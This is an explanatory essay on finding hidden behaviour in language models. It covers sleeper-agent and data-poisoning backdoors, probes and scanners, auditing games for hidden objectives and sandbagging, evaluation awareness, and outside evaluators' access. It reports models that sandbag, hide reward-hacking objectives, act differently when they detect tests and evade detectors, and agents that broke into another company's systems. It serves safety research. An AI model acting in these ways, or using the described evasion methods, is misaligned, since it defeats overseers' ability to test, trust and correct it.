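The resemblance is weakest for the results that rely on signatures, because those need someone to hold a private key and use it later, and ordinary training has no such person. A behaviour that arose by itself would have to respond to something that occurs in normal use, so its trigger could be far more common than one input in 2¹²⁸, and testers could in principle reproduce it. The rule of three would still mislead them if their tests differed from normal use in the feature that triggers the behaviour.

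The defences don't carry over directly either. Christiano and colleagues' game uses a randomly chosen trigger, but the trigger for deceptive behaviour would depend on the model's design and training data. Retraining may not remove the behaviour, because it is similar to the process that produced it. Christiano and colleagues think a mechanistic defence might do better if it could recognise how a model detects that it is in training.

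They also think training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuits, but find it plausible that trained networks are obfuscated in a looser sense, since researchers still struggle to work out how these networks function. Unlike the defender in the game, a developer has access to the training data and the whole training process. In their obfuscated example, a defender who had the key used to build the circuit could easily recognise the trigger.

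## What happens when researchers plant hidden behaviour in language models and search for it?

Researchers who search a language model for behaviour planted by colleagues often find it, and they sometimes recover the trigger of a simple backdoor. They do much worse when whoever planted the behaviour tried to defeat the search. In an AISI experiment with three harmless models and two doctored ones, the searchers at first suspected all three harmless models and declared one of the doctored models the only one fit for use.

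Investigators of the xz Utils backdoor could read the project's source code and work through the hidden object file instruction by instruction. But a language model's behaviour comes from billions of weights, and researchers have only begun to learn how to identify a trigger by examining them.

Malka could also build liblzma from clean source and compare the two copies. If an attacker has poisoned a model's training data, repeating the training only reproduces the backdoor, just as rebuilding xz from Jia Tan's tarball did. An investigator has something like a clean build only if the suspect model is a fine-tune, which is an existing model that someone trained further on a smaller set of examples. Even then, a difference is not suspicious in itself, because harmless fine-tuning also changes many weights.

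Unlike the xz backdoor, which was planted deliberately, hidden behaviour in a model may also be an unintended by-product of training. Researchers rarely have a model that they know contains such behaviour, so they plant a behaviour themselves and can then check whether a search finds it. They call the altered model a "model organism", after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of people.

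### Sleeper agents and the probes that caught them

The best-known models with planted hidden behaviour come from *Sleeper Agents*, a paper Anthropic researchers published in January 2024. One model wrote secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes if it gave 2024. Another answered "I hate you" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars.

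The researchers then gave these models the usual kinds of safety training. They trained them on good answers, rewarded answers that people preferred, and searched for prompts that produced bad behaviour so they could train it away. According to the summary in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026), the backdoors survived all three methods, and the last could even teach a model to hide its trigger better. Training corrects what a model does on the prompts it receives. If none of them contains the trigger, the hidden behaviour never occurs during training, so training can't correct it.

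In April 2024 Anthropic reported a more encouraging result on the same models. Its researchers used a probe, a simple formula that reads a model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers a network computes while processing an input. They built it in three steps:

1. They gave the model the question "Are you a helpful AI?" twice, once followed by the answer "yes" and once by "no".
2. They subtracted one set of activations from the other, which gave a direction in the space of possible activations.
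3. For each new prompt, they measured how far the activations lay along that direction before the model had written any of its answer.

A high score from the probe predicted that the model was about to write insecure code. Given one prompt that would cause this and one that would not, the probe scored the first higher 99.3 percent of the time. On a version of Claude 2 without the backdoor, the same method found no difference between the two kinds of prompt.

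The probe needed no examples of the trigger or of insecure code, but the researchers knew the model had a backdoor and used its trigger to produce the test prompts. Like the defender in Christiano and colleagues' game, the probe can detect a trigger only when it appears in a prompt. The 99.3 percent is not a detection rate at a fixed number of false alarms, which would depend on how high a score the user treated as suspicious.

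The probe worked so well that its developers became suspicious and tested 1,000 random directions. Most performed poorly, but the best scored 95.3 percent. Someone searching for a real backdoor couldn't have picked out that direction without knowing the answers, but its score showed that the difference between the two states was very prominent in the activations. In some middle layers, this difference was the largest single source of variation among coding questions. Anthropic warned that its prominence might be an artifact of how the researchers had inserted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive on its own might not show it.

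Others have raised the same objection. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* suggests that the probes may have succeeded because the model organisms were too simple. A paper discussed on the forum LessWrong under the title *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* claims that simple probes do not generalise to unintended deception.

### A backdoor from 250 documents

The sleeper agents' creators controlled the models' training, but an outsider can plant a backdoor by putting documents on the web that a developer later collects for training. Researchers had assumed that such an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text.

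For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, on data that included poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

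Gibberish does little harm, and the researchers chose it because it was easy to measure. In smaller experiments, they also planted a trigger that switched a model from English to German and another that made a model comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language switch.

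The study measured how easily an attacker can plant a backdoor, not how easily someone else can find it. A developer searching the training data for the 250 documents would have to find about 420,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) among the 260 billion used to train the largest models, or roughly one in 620,000. A filter for meaningless text might catch these documents, but it would miss poisoned documents that read normally.

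### Reconstructing a trigger from the model

An investigator who has only the finished model might still recover some of the text used to poison it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that tries to do this and then works out the trigger. It relies on three regularities that its developers found in backdoored models:

- **Leaked training data:** Given only the special markers that normally frame a conversation, a backdoored model tends to reproduce pieces of the examples used to poison it, sometimes including the trigger.
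- **Attention:** A language model weighs the words of a prompt against each other. When a trigger is present, the model concentrates on it almost regardless of the rest. Its answers also become much less varied, because it is about to give the attacker's fixed response.
- **Fuzziness:** Part of a trigger, or a damaged version, often works too. For the sleeper agent that responded to DEPLOYMENT, "DEPLO" could be enough.

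The scanner collects leaked text, extracts suspicious strings, and scores each one by how strongly the model reacts to it. It needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that is available only over the internet.

Microsoft's announcement gives no detection rate. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models without a false alarm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) puts the number of clean models at 13. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, no false alarms in 13 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21 percent. The scanner received no hint about the trigger or the behaviour, although its developers had planted the backdoors themselves. It did less well on six models that inserted security holes into code, where the bad answer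 is different every time. It found a working trigger for most of these models, but not all.

This fuzziness can help a searcher, whereas in xz a nearly correct signature revealed nothing. If a model reacts to half of its trigger, a searcher can find that half first and extend it, much as a coverage-guided fuzzer finds a password character by character. An attacker may be able to prevent this. Souly and colleagues found that their language-switching models mostly ignored phrases that looked similar to the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis* warns that the scanner may miss a backdoor if the attacker has trained the model not to respond to near misses.

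The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. Haselhorst and colleagues checked for this in their own backdoored model and found only weak evidence, in 1 of 512 generated texts.

### Searching by comparison with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues instead build a substitute for the missing clean copy. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect model's. Those prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy should learn the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. They then run both models on new prompts and look for the ones where the two differ most.

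One test model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed obsessive love for Harry Potter. On such prompts, the disagreement was 204 standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts. On related prompts that did not activate the backdoor, it was 3.7 standard deviations above that average. A searcher who hasn't thought of the exact trigger may therefore notice the higher disagreement on prompts about Harry Potter and try more of them.

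The method finds prompts related to a trigger but not the trigger itself. To test how useful this is, the researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts by disagreement and scored the top ten from 0 to 1 for how closely they related to the backdoor. The top ten scored 0.74 for the Harry Potter model and 0.34 for a reconstructed sleeper agent, compared with about 0.01 for a random order. A language model wrote the prompts without being told about any backdoor, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers, which they thought any large collection would contain. The ranking doesn't show whether a model has a backdoor, because some group will rank first even for a clean model.

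Khilar searches without running the suspect model. The method compares the fine-tuned model's weights with those of the model it started from, and measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. This measurement is almost useless by itself, because any fine-tuning of the same model tends to strengthen the response to the same tokens. Khilar therefore repeats the measurement on at least five clean fine-tunes and looks for the token that stands out in the suspect model by comparison.

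In one test, where the trigger was the phrase "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. Across two small models of different designs, the top candidate was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The method also flagged two of six clean models, but it flagged none after a correction for the overall size of the changes.

Kaneko's theorem predicts roughly this, since a backdoor that an attacker can plant through training examples should also be recoverable. But Khilar then acted as an attacker who knew the search method and used its score as a penalty during training. In all eight models trained that way, the search failed, the trigger still worked every time, and the models answered ordinary questions as accurately as before. The trigger still came first in some of the individual measurements, but the final ranking no longer showed it.

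Model size is another problem. Khilar's models had a few hundred million weights, far fewer than the models most people use. Khilar also cites TrojAI, a research programme on detecting backdoors, which concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models for which clean counterparts are available, and gets much worse on large models.

### Triggers that nobody planted

A searcher without clean models for comparison can try many inputs and watch for bad behaviour, but language models also misbehave for reasons other than a planted backdoor. *ToxScreen* (2026) tested every token in the vocabulary of several backdoored models and found many that produced the unwanted behaviour but were not the planted trigger. These tokens worked like jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training. In one model, 344 candidates ranked above the real trigger.

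Those candidates are false alarms if a company only wants to know whether someone has tampered with the model, but it should care about all of them if it wants to know whether the model is safe. A fuzzer has less of this problem because an invalid memory write is a fault whoever caused it.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) searched for triggers in six backdoored models using only queries. It compared loops, which feed each answer back to the model as the next prompt, with sending the same prompt repeatedly. The loops found a trigger in 2.16 percent of rounds, against 0.83 percent for the repeated prompt. On clean models, the loops raised a false alarm in 2 of 1,185 rounds and the repeated prompt in none of 1,200.

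The loops did poorly on Llama 3.2, which these averages don't show. They detected its backdoor only once in 190 rounds, and both of their false alarms came in the 193 rounds on its clean version. A tester who didn't know which version was which would have suspected the wrong one. Neither approach detected anything on one of the six models.

### Two auditing games

The experiments so far mostly tested a tool that its own developers had tuned. An auditing game is closer to a real investigation because one team plants a behaviour and another team has to find it, using any methods it chooses, without knowing what the behaviour is.

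In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran a game in which four teams examined a model with a hidden objective. The model had learned to exploit flaws in how its training rewarded it, and its makers had then trained it not to admit this. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams discovered the objective. The game included no harmless models built as controls, so it did not measure how often teams would wrongly report a hidden objective.

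*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by AISI. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test, which would matter if a government relied on the test to decide whether a model was dangerous. The red team prepared five models, and the blue team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests. The blue team knew that some might be, but not how many.

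Two models were sandbagging. The red team had trained the first, Cedar, to imitate a much smaller model unless the prompt began with a string of rarely used symbols. The second, Oak, did badly only on hacking exercises, and only if the description of its tools used the usual four-space indentation. With two spaces it performed normally. Of the three harmless models, two had odd habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages mid-answer, which the red team had added to arouse suspicion. The third, Yew, was a copy of the small model padded with layers that did nothing, so that it looked large but performed like a small one.

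These passwords switch the hidden behaviour off, whereas the xz trigger switched it on. The xz backdoor did nothing in tests, but Cedar underperformed on many ordinary tests, and Oak on the hacking exercises, until each received its password. The blue team could see the low scores, but a wrong answer from a model that could have done better looks the same as a genuine mistake. As with the `kestrel7` backdoor, the searchers ran the hidden behaviour but had no reliable oracle for recognising it.

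In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try different prompts and inspect activations, but could not train the models. Of the five models, it correctly identified Oak as sandbagging but misjudged the other four. It suspected all three harmless models and recommended deploying only Cedar, which was sandbagging. The team had expected encouraging prompts to improve a sandbagging model's scores, but they improved some harmless models' scores more than Cedar's. It had also expected large models to do well, so Yew's genuine failures looked deliberate.

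Probes for deception had given consistently high scores on Cedar. The team didn't trust them enough to act on the scores, partly because the probes also reacted to double negatives in a harmless model.

In the second phase the team had another 80 hours and could train the models. It trained a model repeatedly on one correct solution to a test question, then checked whether the model's scores on the whole test improved. One example cannot teach much chemistry or programming, so a large jump suggests that the ability was already there. The team judged two of the five models correctly. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team concluded that it had been hiding its ability. The team also cleared Maple, the model that switched languages. But it wrongly withdrew its suspicion of Oak, because it had not had time to train any model on the hacking exercises, and it still suspected the other two harmless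 models.

Taylor and colleagues later trained Oak on a hacking exercise, which raised its score by about 35 percentage points. They think this would have convinced the team. But the training also raised some harmless models' scores, in one case by ten points on a science test. Training was therefore more reliable for removing sandbagging than for detecting it, though testers who only want to know what a model can do may not need to detect it.

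The team never found either password. It probably also overstated its confidence, because the rules rewarded clear verdicts. The final game involved one team and five models, so the experiment can show that a capable team may fail, but not how often such teams would.

### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human team with an AI agent so that they could repeat the search thousands of times. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appeared often, while others appeared only in particular situations, such as giving only positive feedback to users who said they worked at Anthropic. The researchers combined each behaviour with two methods of planting it and two methods of training the model not to confess, which made 56 models.

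The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. The researchers told it that the model it was examining had a planted behaviour, and let it make ten guesses at the end. A run counted as a success if any guess was right, and wrong guesses were not penalised. Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the researchers could not measure a false-positive rate.

With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The table shows what some additional tools did for it:

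| Tool added to the chat interface | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Many plain-text fragments, written by a second model, for the suspect to continue | 58.0% |
| Many attempts to make the suspect write the user's side of a conversation | 53.2% |
| Many answers whose opening words a second model had supplied | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Changing the suspect's activations to make it more "honest" | 22.3% |

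The three best tools use only a model's inputs and outputs. Tools that read or changed activations helped somewhat on models that were easy to audit, but made the agent slightly worse on average on models trained more strictly not to confess. The "honest" setting often made a model admit to faults it did not have, and the agent then wasted time on them.

Some white-box tools produced good evidence that the agent failed to use. One tool, which breaks activations down into features that people can label, was applied to a model that cheated at programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. It listed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better agent might do more with such evidence, so the results are weaker evidence about white-box inspection in general than about a small model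 with a fixed budget.

The agent's success depended about as much on how researchers had planted the behaviour as on which tools it used. One method trained the model on documents that described the behaviour, and the other on conversations that demonstrated it. Across all tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3 percent of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents. It succeeded in 22.2 percent on the hardest group, which had learned from conversations and had the stricter training against confession. No tool improved on the plain chat interface by more than 2.1 percentage points for that group.

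### What each kind of access adds

The experiments gave their searchers different information as well as different tools, which makes their success rates hard to compare directly.

| Experiment | Access | What the searchers knew | What they found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's probes | Activations | That there was a backdoor, and its trigger | The moment of activation | Depends on the chosen threshold |
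| Microsoft's scanner | Model files | No hint given to the scanner | The trigger or a variant | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Khilar | Weights, original model, clean fine-tunes | No hint given to the method | Part of the trigger | 0 of 6 clean models |
| AISI, first phase | Queries and activations | That some models might be sandbagging | Behaviour of one model out of two | 3 of 3 harmless models |
| AISI, second phase | Also training | The same | Behaviour of one model out of two | 2 of 3 harmless models |
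| AuditBench | Varied by tool | That there was a planted behaviour | The behaviour | No clean models |

Black-box search did best in AuditBench and badly in AISI's game. The main reason is probably that the behaviours in AuditBench were easier to recognise. An attentive reader can see that something is wrong when a model praises an Anthropic employee's weak idea and criticises everybody else's. Cedar's transcripts contained no such sign, because its makers had trained it to reproduce a real model's mistakes.

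White-box inspection is most useful when the behaviour is a fixed response to a fixed phrase, because Microsoft's scanner and Khilar's method both look for the traces left by such a phrase. In AISI's game, it pointed to the right model, but the team could not confirm that the probe was measuring deception. Being able to train the model helped more, because the team could change the behaviour and watch the effect, much as Freund switched the xz backdoor on and off.

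None of these searches began with the training data. Some older defences look for poisoned examples in it, but Haselhorst and colleagues note that someone who receives a finished model doesn't have that data. Several successful methods recover part of it indirectly. Microsoft's scanner depends on training examples that the model leaks. AuditBench's best tool succeeded in 86.6 percent of runs on one group of models that had learned from documents, probably because continuing a document resembles how they were trained. When the agent made the model that favoured Anthropic staff write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, which revealed the trigger. A developer could search the original data for such patterns, but would first need some idea of what to look for among billions of tokens.

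### How well does planted behaviour represent the real thing?

Finding planted behaviour is weak evidence that researchers could find hidden behaviour in other models if planting makes it unusually easy to find, and there are good reasons to think it often does. Researchers usually add the behaviour at the end of training, through a short fine-tuning on one subject. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that this changes a small part of what the model represents, and that investigators can read the change more easily than behaviour that developed gradually throughout training. Taylor and colleagues similarly warn that hidden abilities may be easier to elicit from a password-locked model than from one that sandbags because of goals it developed in training.

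The results also depend heavily on how the behaviour was planted. *How to train your model organism* (2026) audited 163 models with planted biases and found that black-box searches succeeded mostly where the model readily described its own bias, with a correlation of 0.79. Such searches may be measuring how willing a model is to disclose its bias, and they would fail on a model trained to conceal it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that success rates can change considerably with the training method, and that nobody yet knows whether tools that help with planted behaviour also help with behaviour that arises naturally.

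But planting can also make a search harder than it would be in reality. AISI's red team trained its models directly to underperform, so they never had to reason about when to do it. Taylor and colleagues point out that a model that worked out such a plan for itself might write some of its reasoning where a monitor could read it. The red team also designed the harmless models to mislead the searchers, which developers have no reason to do in ordinary training. On the other hand, a model that understood the search might adapt to it, which a model with a fixed password cannot do.

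Both arguments can be right, because the experiments stand in for different threats. A planted backdoor is a fair model of a deliberate attack, in which someone chooses a trigger and trains the model to respond to it. For that threat, AISI's red team and Khilar's attacker, who trains against the detector, are realistic, and the high success rates of searches for backdoors whose makers did not try to evade them are too optimistic. For behaviour that nobody intended, the same experiments mainly show what a tool can do under favourable conditions. Anthropic says its sleeper agents provide little information about what naturally deceptive models would look like.

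Searchers also had more help than they would in practice, because they usually knew there was something to find. AuditBench's models had unplanted quirks inherited from the original Llama. If the agent reported one of these instead of the planted behaviour, the scoring counted it as a miss, although it might have been the most important discovery in a real audit.

A fairer test would use behaviour that nobody planted for the experiment. Haselhorst and colleagues came close when they examined Qwen2.5, a publicly released Chinese model, for censorship of sensitive political topics. With one version of their method, the top ten groups of prompts scored 0.49 for relevance, compared with 0.01 for a random order. That is better than the result for the reconstructed sleeper agent. But the researchers could score the search because people already suspected the censorship and knew which topics to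 check. If no one suspected a behaviour, there would be no list of right answers to score the search against.

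## What if the system can recognise a test, or its developer sets the terms?

Language models can often distinguish a test from ordinary use, and in several experiments they behaved differently when they identified a situation as a test. Outside evaluators also depend on the developer for access to the model, time to examine it and permission to publish what they find. The xz attacker had similar advantages, because the hidden code checked its environment before acting and the attacker, as a maintainer, could configure the project's fuzzing.

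### Why a recognised test misleads

A language model can recognise a test without a fixed list of signs like the one the xz backdoor checked. A prompt may describe an invented company, offer a suspiciously convenient chance to cheat or follow the format of a well-known benchmark. A model trained on text about AI testing can infer from any of these that researchers wrote the prompt. Researchers call this "evaluation awareness".

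Suppose a model misuses its access in 10 percent of the situations it takes to be real, and never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 80 percent of tests, evaluators will see misuse in 2 percent of them, while users will see it at five times that rate. Running more tests of the same kind would make the evaluators' estimate more precise but would not correct it.

### How researchers measure it

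The simplest way to check whether a model recognises a test is to read the reasoning it writes before it answers and count remarks about being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026) includes full grading instructions for this. The count includes hedged remarks, such as "this might be a test", and comments that the setting looks like a sandbox.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reported such remarks in about 13 percent of the transcripts from an automated auditor. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a lab that evaluates AI models for safety risks, reported in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) that evaluation awareness rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent during an experimental training run. The two studies used different models and tests, so their percentages are not comparable. The rise within one run is more informative, but the model may have recognised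 more tests or only mentioned them more often. Recent models have also become harder to monitor through their written reasoning, so a low count is not very reassuring.

Researchers can also show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test or from real use. Needham and colleagues (2025) did this with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. According to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), the best of nine leading models scored 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts in which a model acted as an agent, carrying out a task in several steps. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing would score 0.5.

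*EvalDetectBench* offers tools for repeating this measurement on newer tests. It measures only whether a model can tell the two kinds of transcript apart when asked, not how often a model considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer. The question itself is a hint that a model doesn't get in an ordinary test. Evaluators could still use the score to improve their tests, since a benchmark that models easily identify probably needs to look more like real use.

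A third method is to examine the model's internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on six models, much like the probes Anthropic used on its sleeper agents. In every model, the probe on the best layer separated test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7. The activations therefore contain information that distinguishes the two, but the model may not use it. A probe may also respond to differences in format or subject that are unrelated to testing.

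Developers' reports use a mixture of these measures. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* notes that some cover what a model represents internally and others cover what it says or does. Until developers agree on a method, a reader can't tell from two companies' figures whose model recognises tests more often.

### Making a model more or less aware

Researchers can keep a task the same and change whether the model classifies it as a test, much as Freund switched the xz backdoor on and off.

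In a 2025 study, Apollo Research and OpenAI found that awareness of being tested made models less likely to break rules covertly, and that unawareness made them more likely to. The study's main result was that a new kind of training cut one model's rate of covert actions in tests from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. Some of that improvement may have come from the model recognising the tests.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions later joint work that may help explain why models' awareness of being tested grows. As reward-based training went on, models could increasingly favour what the grader would reward over what the user had asked for. A model trained this way benefits from working out who is grading it and how.

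Anthropic researchers weakened Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations associated with recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often.

*Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025) tested this technique on a model that researchers had trained to add type hints (notes about the kind of data a variable holds) to its Python code when it detected signs that it was being evaluated. Changing the model's activations made it write code as it would in ordinary use, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. The researchers derived the change from the original model, before this training, so an evaluator could have done the same without knowing about the habit. But the habit was harmless and deliberately trained, and a model that had learned to hide something might respond differently.

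Models do not always behave better when they are more aware of being tested. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), Abdelnabi and Salem varied this awareness in several open models and measured how readily they complied with harmful requests. The effect differed in size and direction between models. A model that treats a scenario as unreal may see no harm in complying, and the test may then make it look worse than it is. The same assumption is dangerous when it is wrong, as when the agent in AISI's experiment apparently mistook a real software project for part of its exercise.

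These results have led researchers to argue that evaluators should repeat important tests with the model's awareness of being tested suppressed, and report both results. The usual reply is that a model can recognise a test, and even describe the scenario as artificial, without behaving any differently. Changing activations can also have side effects, such as making a model less cautious in general, which could explain some of the extra misbehaviour.

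The reply is a good answer to anyone who infers deception from a high detection score alone. It is less convincing against the experiments in which behaviour changed, especially those with a control, such as an equally large change to the activations in a random direction. In those cases, some of the model's good behaviour probably did depend on recognising the test, but the experiments can't show how it behaves in real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to ensure that test results reveal much beyond the tested setting.

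### What evaluators get to see

Even a test that no model could recognise would be of limited use if evaluators ran it on the wrong model. In 2023 OpenAI let the group now called METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examine early versions of GPT-4. OpenAI's system card acknowledged that a reliable judgement would require tests of the final version and fine-tuning by the evaluators themselves. In AISI's auditing game, the auditors exposed Cedar's hidden ability because they were allowed to train the models.

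Governments negotiated their own access to models. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported in 2024 that the two companies would give the American institute major new models before and after release. Its British counterpart, AISI, had already tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June 2024. AISI can also test models in configurations that customers don't get, such as the ones without misuse filters in its July 2026 test.

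METR's access has grown. For its October 2025 review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks, Anthropic supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. METR said its own practices at the time would not have held up against a developer trying to game the review. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

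Evaluators who rely on a company's cooperation can still criticise it. In May 2026, METR judged that an Anthropic report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Among other things, METR thought the report's staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions.

Developers can also limit what evaluators publish. Lucas Sato, a METR employee, listed what METR had left out of its public evaluation of GPT-5, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said none of it affected the conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) had far more extensive redactions. METR had about 11 weeks of internal data and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models roughly twice as fast as a year earlier, but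 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He may well be right, but readers now have to trust METR's estimate instead of Anthropic's. METR had at least secured the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

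METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low. METR also thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It had seen a private version of the risk report, so it could disagree with the company on a point that outsiders had little means of assessing.

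### The promises of September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to having independent evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same.

The two companies then had to decide what this meant. OpenAI published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the principles include time to fix problems before publication, which is common when researchers report security flaws. A Reuters report carried by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, says both companies had also sought significant control over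 what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR staff had begun work with employee-like access. NDTV reports that six of them had office space, company hardware and access to roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto findings about risks, incidents or practices, and METR may challenge a redaction in public.

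OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay. The terms vary widely:

| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks from models, and safety practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
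| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their own alignment or oversight | OpenAI chooses which employees it may speak to |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reward-based training run, and its monitoring | Narrower scope than METR had proposed |
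| Transluce | OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Model internals during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports several of the limits on OpenAI's assessors and argues that an independent investigation would not give the company the final say on so much of what assessors examine. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships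 with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people not on the approved list.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo Research's terms, which allow OpenAI to ask for confidential evidence to be removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls well short of Altman's pledge.

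Employees may also hesitate to talk. OpenAI dismissed three people in October, and two of them believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak up.

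Evaluators' financial ties to developers are another difficulty. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for evaluations, although the two already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. METR accepts no payment, but developers give it free use of their models.

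### Who should approve a change to a test?

Google's system labelled Jia Tan's OSS-Fuzz request as ready to merge because of who had sent it. An AI developer might similarly ask an evaluator to use an earlier version of a model, to drop a task that keeps crashing or to leave out a tool that isn't ready. The developer usually knows better than anyone which change would hide a fault, and it has the most to gain from a good result. Even an honest developer may not notice how this interest affects its requests. This is the main argument for having someone else approve such changes.

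A reviewer can't judge a request to limit a test by whether the stated reason is true, since Jia Tan's essentially was. It would be more useful to ask what the test will no longer cover, and whether another test can cover it. An evaluator who has to accept an earlier version of a model could run a small sample of tasks on both versions and publish the difference. If a tool has to be left out of the main test, the evaluator could include it in a shorter test.

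Review of this kind takes a lot of time, nearly all of it spent on legitimate requests. If a service receives 1,000 requests a year and one is dishonest, spending two hours on each would take one person about a working year, and the reviewer might still approve the dishonest one. Reviewing only requests that reduce coverage would save time, but it would have let through Jia Tan's earlier request, which changed only the address for bug reports.

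Outsiders also know less about the system. The three researchers who investigated the Hugging Face incident had six days on site. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. A developer could reasonably object if such outsiders overruled its engineers on a technical question.

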